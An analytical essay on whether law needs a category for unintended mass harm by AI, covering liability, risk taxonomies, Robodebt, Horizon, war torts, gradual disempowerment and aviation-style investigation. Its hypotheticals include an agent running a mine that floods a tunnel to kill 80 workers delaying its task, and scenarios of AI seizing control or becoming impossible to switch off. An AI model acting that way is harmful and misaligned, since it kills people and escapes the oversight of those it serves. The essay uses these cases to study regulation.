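### Would it keep useful systems off the market?

A model can cause deaths and still prevent more than it causes. Suppose human error in a hospital network used to cause 300 deaths a year and the model causes 110. ARCH would make the developer pay for the 110 deaths and give it no credit for the 190 prevented. If the hospitals cannot pay the developer enough to cover the compensation, it might withdraw the model, and the old death rate would return. A negligence rule would protect a developer that had tested the model properly.

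One reply is that a strictly liable developer may still sell the model. It can add the expected compensation to the price, and hospitals that used to pay for their staff's fatal errors should be willing to pay more for a system that makes fewer. This holds only if hospitals were paying for those errors. Many victims of medical error never sue, so the developer could owe more for 110 deaths than the hospitals paid for 300.

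Immunity also has drawbacks. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, compare immunity with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The law helped create the modern internet, but it also removed much of the pressure on platforms to deal with the harm they spread.

Congress found a better compromise for vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the American market and threatened the supply. A 1986 law restricted such suits and created a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. SB 3444 offered developers similar protection from lawsuits but included no such fund.

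## Does unintended mass harm by AI systems need its own category?

Legislators can compensate the victims of a disaster without classifying the disaster. Regulators need categories more, because they use them to tell developers what to test for and report. AI risk researchers have had names for unintended harm for years, but most American laws and bills cover it only partly, or only under one reading of an ambiguous clause.

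### How researchers sort AI risks

Analysts used to divide AI risks into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out harm that occurs when nobody misuses the technology and nothing breaks. They point to Europe's railways in 1914. The trains ran as planned, but the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise its whole army at once or not at all, and some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war.

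Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural perspective on risk. One way to apply it is to ask whether the harm would have been prevented if a single person had behaved differently. If keeping a terrorist away from the system would have prevented it, "misuse" describes the harm well enough. If a more careful engineer would have prevented it, "accident" does. If the danger would have been much the same either way, the cause lies in the incentives that everyone faced.

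Many accidents have both kinds of cause. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project. Replacing one engineer would not have removed those pressures. Only the backup driver pleaded guilty to a crime.

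The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a separate category for risks with mainly structural causes would have vague boundaries, because incentives play some part in nearly every accident. Such vagueness is tolerable in a research agenda but not in a statute.

People also disagree about what "accident" implies. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places unintended catastrophes caused by negligence somewhere between accidents and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies there that the word doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

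*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harm into six types by who created the technology and what they expected or wanted. The last column of the table translates each type into the Model Penal Code's terms.

| Type | What the creators expected or wanted | Closest mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is accountable | Nobody's to assess |
| Bigger than expected | No major effect on society | Negligence at most |
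| Worse than expected | A major effect, but no serious harm | Negligence at most |
| Wilful indifference | Profit or influence, with harm as a side effect | Recklessness or knowledge |
| Criminal weaponization | Harm, on behalf of a non-state group | Purpose |
| State weaponization | Harm, on behalf of a government | Purpose |

In four of the six types, nobody sets out to hurt anyone. But the questions used to classify cases are about the creators, so a case where a terrorist gets help from an ordinary commercial model is hard to classify. The terrorist wants people to die, while the developer may only have underestimated what its product could do.

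Critch and Russell illustrate diffusion of responsibility with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. But a harm can seem to have no culprit simply because investigators have not found one yet. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing large orders that he meant to cancel. American authorities said that his orders had contributed to the crash, though economists still argue about how much.

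*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles risks named in existing frameworks. Its March 2026 version lists 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Of the risks they could classify by cause, Slattery and colleagues coded 35 percent as intentional, 35 percent as unintentional, and the rest as not clearly either. They attributed 42 percent to AI systems and 38 percent to human decisions.

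They call a risk intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", which covers much more than harm caused on purpose. The driverless lorry that correctly predicted five deaths on the short road would count as causing them intentionally, although the deaths did not help it deliver its cargo. The percentages also describe what authors chose to list, not how often each kind of harm occurs.

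MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* applies the same coding to reports of actual harm in a public database. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Some of that rise is probably real, since fraud and scams make up a growing share of the incidents. But a language model does the coding, and the reports are voluntary, so unintended harm may be underreported. A patient whom a hospital program ranked too low in the queue may never find out, whereas a man who loses his savings to a cloned voice knows he is a victim.

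The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, sorts AI risks into three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Only malicious use involves someone who wants to do harm. The report uses "systemic" for the effects of widespread deployment across society, while the EU's AI Act uses the term differently. A program that ranks emergency patients badly is malfunctioning, but if doctors rely on it so heavily that they stop noticing its mistakes, the resulting deaths are partly systemic.

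Researchers therefore have plenty of categories for harm that nobody intended. What remains open is whether the law should have one too.

### Robodebt, Horizon and Facebook

Some computer systems have already harmed people on a large scale without anyone intending it. The best-documented of these systems did not use AI in the modern sense.

From 2015, Australia's government used a program called Robodebt to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and calculate that she owed the government money. Recipients then had to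 prove that they didn't owe it, often with payslips several years old.

By the time Australia's Robodebt scheme stopped in 2019, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

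Newspapers often quote a much larger figure from government data, which showed that 2,030 people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving one of the letters. That figure counts all deaths, including those that would have happened anyway. Robodebt could have caused anywhere from a handful of deaths to a great many, and the published data are not enough to narrow the range.

Robodebt calculated debts by division, without any AI. It was also not a pure accident, because government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way lacked a legal basis, and officials went ahead. They did not want anyone to die, but some of them were at least reckless about whether the debts were real.

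The British Post Office's Horizon scandal is a similar case. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Bugs could make it show that money was missing when it was not. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as theft or false accounting by the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and British courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases brought by the Post Office and other prosecutors. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

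Horizon was ordinary software. Its errors did far more harm because English courts presume that a computer is working properly unless there is evidence that it isn't, and the sub-postmasters could not see the records that would have provided it. Some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about the bugs while the prosecutions continued. A campaigner who cites Horizon as harm without intent should therefore add that people made the decisions to prosecute.

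The 13 suicides linked to Horizon are far below the threshold in most American AI laws and bills, and nobody knows how many people died because of Robodebt, so neither scandal is an established case of mass death. They are better evidence of how harm builds up. The harm came through hundreds of thousands of letters and hundreds of separate trials, and no single day looked like a disaster. People who complained were told for years that theirs was an isolated case.

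Facebook's role in Myanmar involved both AI and mass death. The company's ranking system uses machine learning to predict which posts a user will react to, and shows those posts more prominently. Many people reacted to posts that attacked the Rohingya. UN investigators wrote in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". The company accepted that year that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the algorithms had actively amplified posts attacking the Rohingya.

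Nobody has shown that anyone at Facebook wanted the Rohingya harmed, although activists had warned the company for several years. But soldiers attacked Rohingya villages deliberately, so only the company's contribution was unintended. It is also impossible to say how many people would have lived if Facebook had shown posts in chronological order, since the army would still have had its weapons and plans.

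None of these is a clear case of an AI system killing many people by mistake. The argument for a new category rests partly on the expectation that such a case will occur.

### War torts

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made the best-known proposal for a new category. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) considers weapons that select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Such a weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. War crimes require wilful conduct, meaning intent or, for some violations, recklessness. Crootof argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable without it.

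Crootof would leave the definition of war crimes alone and add a body of tort law beside it. Tort law makes people pay for wrongs, including careless ones, without treating them as criminals. She notes that it took its modern form during the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many people, and that international law has largely ignored it. Under her proposal, a state whose weapon committed a serious violation of the laws of war would owe compensation for a "war tort".

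A state has already paid compensation for something like a war tort, though not under that name. In 1988 an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The crew decided to fire, so the weapon was not autonomous. The United States never accepted legal liability, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. If war torts had existed, the families would have had a right to compensation instead of depending on a settlement between two hostile governments.

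Human Rights Watch argues that compensation is not enough. It says that neither criminal nor civil law ensures adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons, and that victims need to see a guilty person condemned. This is a good objection when a commander was careless and his government only pays compensation. It is much weaker when nobody is guilty, which is the situation Crootof had in mind. The deeper disagreement is over whether states will agree to ban these weapons. Crootof thinks a ban is unlikely to work, and if she is correct, a right to compensation is better than nothing.

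The war tort proposal is hard to adapt to civilian AI. A war tort still requires a violation of the laws of war, which already prohibit specific acts, such as attacking civilians. No comparable rules limit how many patients a triage program may misjudge. A peacetime version would therefore have to define the wrong by its result, or by a standard of care that does not yet exist.

### Harm that adds up

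A second argument for a new category concerns the timing of harm. Most discussion of how AI could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation focuses on a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an alternative, "accumulative" path, in which false information weakens trust, cyberattacks damage markets and automation disrupts the economy. A society could survive each of these disruptions, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock sets off irreversible failures that spread from one system to another. A regulator who assesses each disruption separately will find that none reaches a threshold for catastrophe.

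*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how AI could cause mass harm without a sudden final event. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. If AI systems do the work, that influence weakens, even if every step looks sensible to the person who takes it. Critch and Russell tell a similar story about a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade mostly with one another. Consumers enjoy cheap goods for years. By the time the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

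*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts like these assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their power. But advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors. If institutions were breaking down, those might fail too, and the process could stop long before it reached the outcome these accounts predict.

Even if the scenarios are convincing, they would be hard to write into law. For example, a company cannot report the erosion of a society's resilience within 15 days of discovering it. Kasirzadeh says that a critical threshold would need careful risk assessment and regular revision, and leaves evaluating one to other work. Robodebt and Horizon support a more modest claim, that many small events can add up to a very large harm. The American laws exclude such harm because they count only deaths from a single incident.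 The ARCH model bill's twelve-month count is a rare exception.

### Objections to a new category

Sudden, unintended disasters don't seem to need a new category, because legislators could cover them by drafting the existing ones better. The EU's definition of a serious incident already covers unintended deaths. If California removed the reference to murder from its own definition and counted any conduct by a model, that definition would cover the hospital overdose too. Better drafting doesn't help with slow disasters, because even the EU's definition applies only when someone connects a death to an AI system, and a doctor who sees one elderly patient die in a busy week has no reason to make that connection.

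Another worry is that a category for unintended harm would include ordinary accidents. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) assesses OpenAI's proposal for a federal law covering only the most severe risks. She accepts that a narrow mandate is in principle easier to administer, though it leaves out everyday harms such as fraud and discrimination. Officials know how to count deaths, but Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure two of the risks on OpenAI's list, loss of control and AI systems improving themselves.

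Unintended deaths from AI systems are hard to count fairly. Suppose a medical chatbot handles 100 million consultations a year and makes one fatal error per million, while doctors doing the same work would make two. The chatbot would be involved in 100 deaths a year, enough to pass most thresholds for mass harm, even though replacing it with doctors would lead to 100 more. Counting only excess deaths, measured against the practice the system replaced, would avoid this result. But that figure would not show whether the developer could have cheaply halved the remaining errors and failed to do so.

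The most serious difficulty is establishing causation. In a country whose hospitals see 24 million emergency patients a year, of whom 120,000 die, a triage program that caused 2,000 extra deaths over three years would raise the death rate by about half a percent. A hospital with 600 such deaths a year would have three or four more, but its yearly total commonly varies by about 25 through chance alone. Across the whole country, the rise could be distinguished from chance, but not from the effects of a bad flu season, an ageing population or a shortage of nurses.

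Regulators can make this harm easier to detect if they act before every hospital uses the program. If hospitals adopt it in random order over two years, statisticians can compare hospitals that have it with those still waiting, since both groups face the same flu and the same shortages. The comparison would not show whether the program caused a particular patient's death, but it could justify investigating or withdrawing the program. How much proof is enough depends on what the category is for, since a duty to investigate requires far less proof than a conviction.

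A final objection is that people might take the label less seriously if it also covered unintended harm. Defenders of a narrow definition of genocide reasonably make the same argument, because to use that word is to accuse somebody of a terrible crime. If legislators called every faulty medical program a "catastrophe", people would soon stop taking the word seriously. But a category for unintended harm doesn't need a name that implies guilt. "Accident" is a mild word for a disaster, yet after two accidents regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, in the United States for 20 months.

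### How aviation investigates without blame

Civil aviation has for decades defined accidents mostly by their results. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying, an accident is broadly an event during a flight in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is badly damaged or disappears. The country where it happens must investigate. The investigation's only purpose under the annex is to prevent further accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability".

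After the first 737 MAX crash, Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's reliance on a single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part, and gaps in the airline's maintenance records. They did not have to decide whether anyone at Boeing was reckless. American prosecutors pursued that sort of question separately and brought a fraud case. Regulators grounded the planes within days of the second crash, years before any court considered who was at fault.

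The separation helps keep people willing to disclose mistakes. American law keeps the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, out of lawsuits for damages, so an engineer can explain a mistake to the board with less fear that its report will be used in court. Pilots who promptly report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate.

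In aviation, intent affects who investigates a crash and what protection people get. If the US attorney general decides that a crash may have been a crime, the FBI leads the investigation. When a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps in 2015, killing 150 people, French safety investigators still studied the crash alongside prosecutors. They recommended changes to how airlines and doctors deal with pilots' mental illness, which a criminal case against the dead co-pilot would not have produced.

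An AI investigator would need the same legal foundations. The United States created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 on roughly this model, and its report on a Chinese break-in at Microsoft was widely praised. But the board was not established by statute and had no power to demand evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating another large breach.

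Aviation's model also depends on crashes being hard to miss. Investigators know the date, the place and the names of the dead, and they usually recover a flight recorder. If 2,000 deaths were scattered across a hospital system, someone would first have to notice that there was anything to investigate. Hospital regulators are a better guide for such cases. In England, unusually high death rates at Stafford Hospital helped to prompt an official investigation in 2008, which found appalling care. The death rates were sufficient grounds for an investigation, but they could not be used to identify which patients would have lived with better care. Press reports that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died needlessly went well beyond what the statistics could establish.

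### Four definitions compared

The choice between definitions is easier to judge with specific cases. Suppose a legislature is considering the following four:

- **Result alone.** AI systems materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident.
- **Result plus listed ways.** The same, but the deaths must come about through a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or other serious crime by the system itself, or loss of control. This is close to how ARI summarises California's SB 53.
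- **Result plus developer fault.** The same as result alone, but a developer must have been at least negligent.
- **Cumulative harm.** An AI system causes at least 500 excess deaths within three years, compared with the practice it replaced. No single incident is necessary.

In the first test case, a terrorist uses a model's expert advice to make a pathogen that kills 300 people. In the second, an agent that runs a mine floods a tunnel to get rid of 80 workers who are delaying its task. In the third, a triage program underrates older patients' symptoms and causes 2,000 excess deaths over three years, with never more than a few people dying in one hospital on the same day. In the fourth, control systems from five electricity firms each work as designed, but they react to one another during a heatwave and cut off a city's power for two days, and 150 people die.

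| Definition | Bioweapon attack | Agent that chooses to kill | Triage program | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result alone | Covered | Covered | Missed, because there is no single incident | Covered |
| Result plus listed ways | Covered | Covered | Missed, for the same reason and because no listed way applies | Probably missed: no weapon, crime or loss of control |
| Result plus developer fault | Covered only if the developer's safeguards were careless | Covered only if the developer was careless | Missed, even if the developer was careless | Probably missed: each firm may have taken reasonable care |
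| Cumulative harm | Missed | Missed | Covered, if the statistics hold up | Missed |

A definition based on result alone works best for sudden events, but it also covers accidents that other agencies already handle, such as a self-driving coach going off a bridge with 60 passengers. A legislature could exempt those accidents. It could also drop the single-incident rule to cover the triage deaths, but then almost any AI product with enough users would eventually pass 50 deaths, including the chatbot that makes half as many fatal errors as doctors.

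The list of ways in the second definition includes little that it shouldn't, but legislators can list only the disasters they have thought of. Even blackouts are already a known danger. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after lines in Ohio touched trees and a bug in a utility's alarm software kept its operators from noticing. Officials counted six deaths in New York City, but epidemiologists later estimated about 90 excess deaths there. Researchers also pay little attention to harm from several AI systems interacting, which Slattery and colleagues found in only 7 percent of the frameworks they reviewed.

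Developer fault is a sensible condition for some kinds of liability, but requiring it in a definition of catastrophic harm gives the strangest results. If the developer had good safeguards and the terrorist got past them, 300 deaths would not count as catastrophic harm. The definition would also exclude the case of the agent in the mine if its developer had tested it as carefully as anyone knew how, though regulators would have the most to learn from that case. It would include the coach crash if the developer had been careless, so it doesn't even keep out ordinary accidents. And because establishing fault takes months or years, nobody could use the definition to decide what a company must report this week.

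The cumulative class covers only the triage program. It is especially prone to false alarms. If a regulator monitored 200 harmless programs and flagged any whose death rate was so high that it would occur by chance only one time in twenty, about ten would look deadly. The 500-death minimum would remove some of these, and a second comparison in different hospitals would remove most of the others. Any minimum would also exclude some harmful programs, and this one would miss a program that kills 150 people a year indefinitely.

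No single definition in the table covers all four cases, but the definition based on result alone and the cumulative class together do. This suggests that only slow harm needs a new category. A definition based on deaths covers sudden disasters that nobody intended along with deliberate ones, provided it doesn't refer to crimes. The evidence for slow harm, however, is a comparison of death rates, which no company will produce just because the law requires it to report incidents. A workable rule might require any developer whose system makes triage decisions for more than a million patients a year to introduce the system in stages and give the regulator the death rates at each stage.
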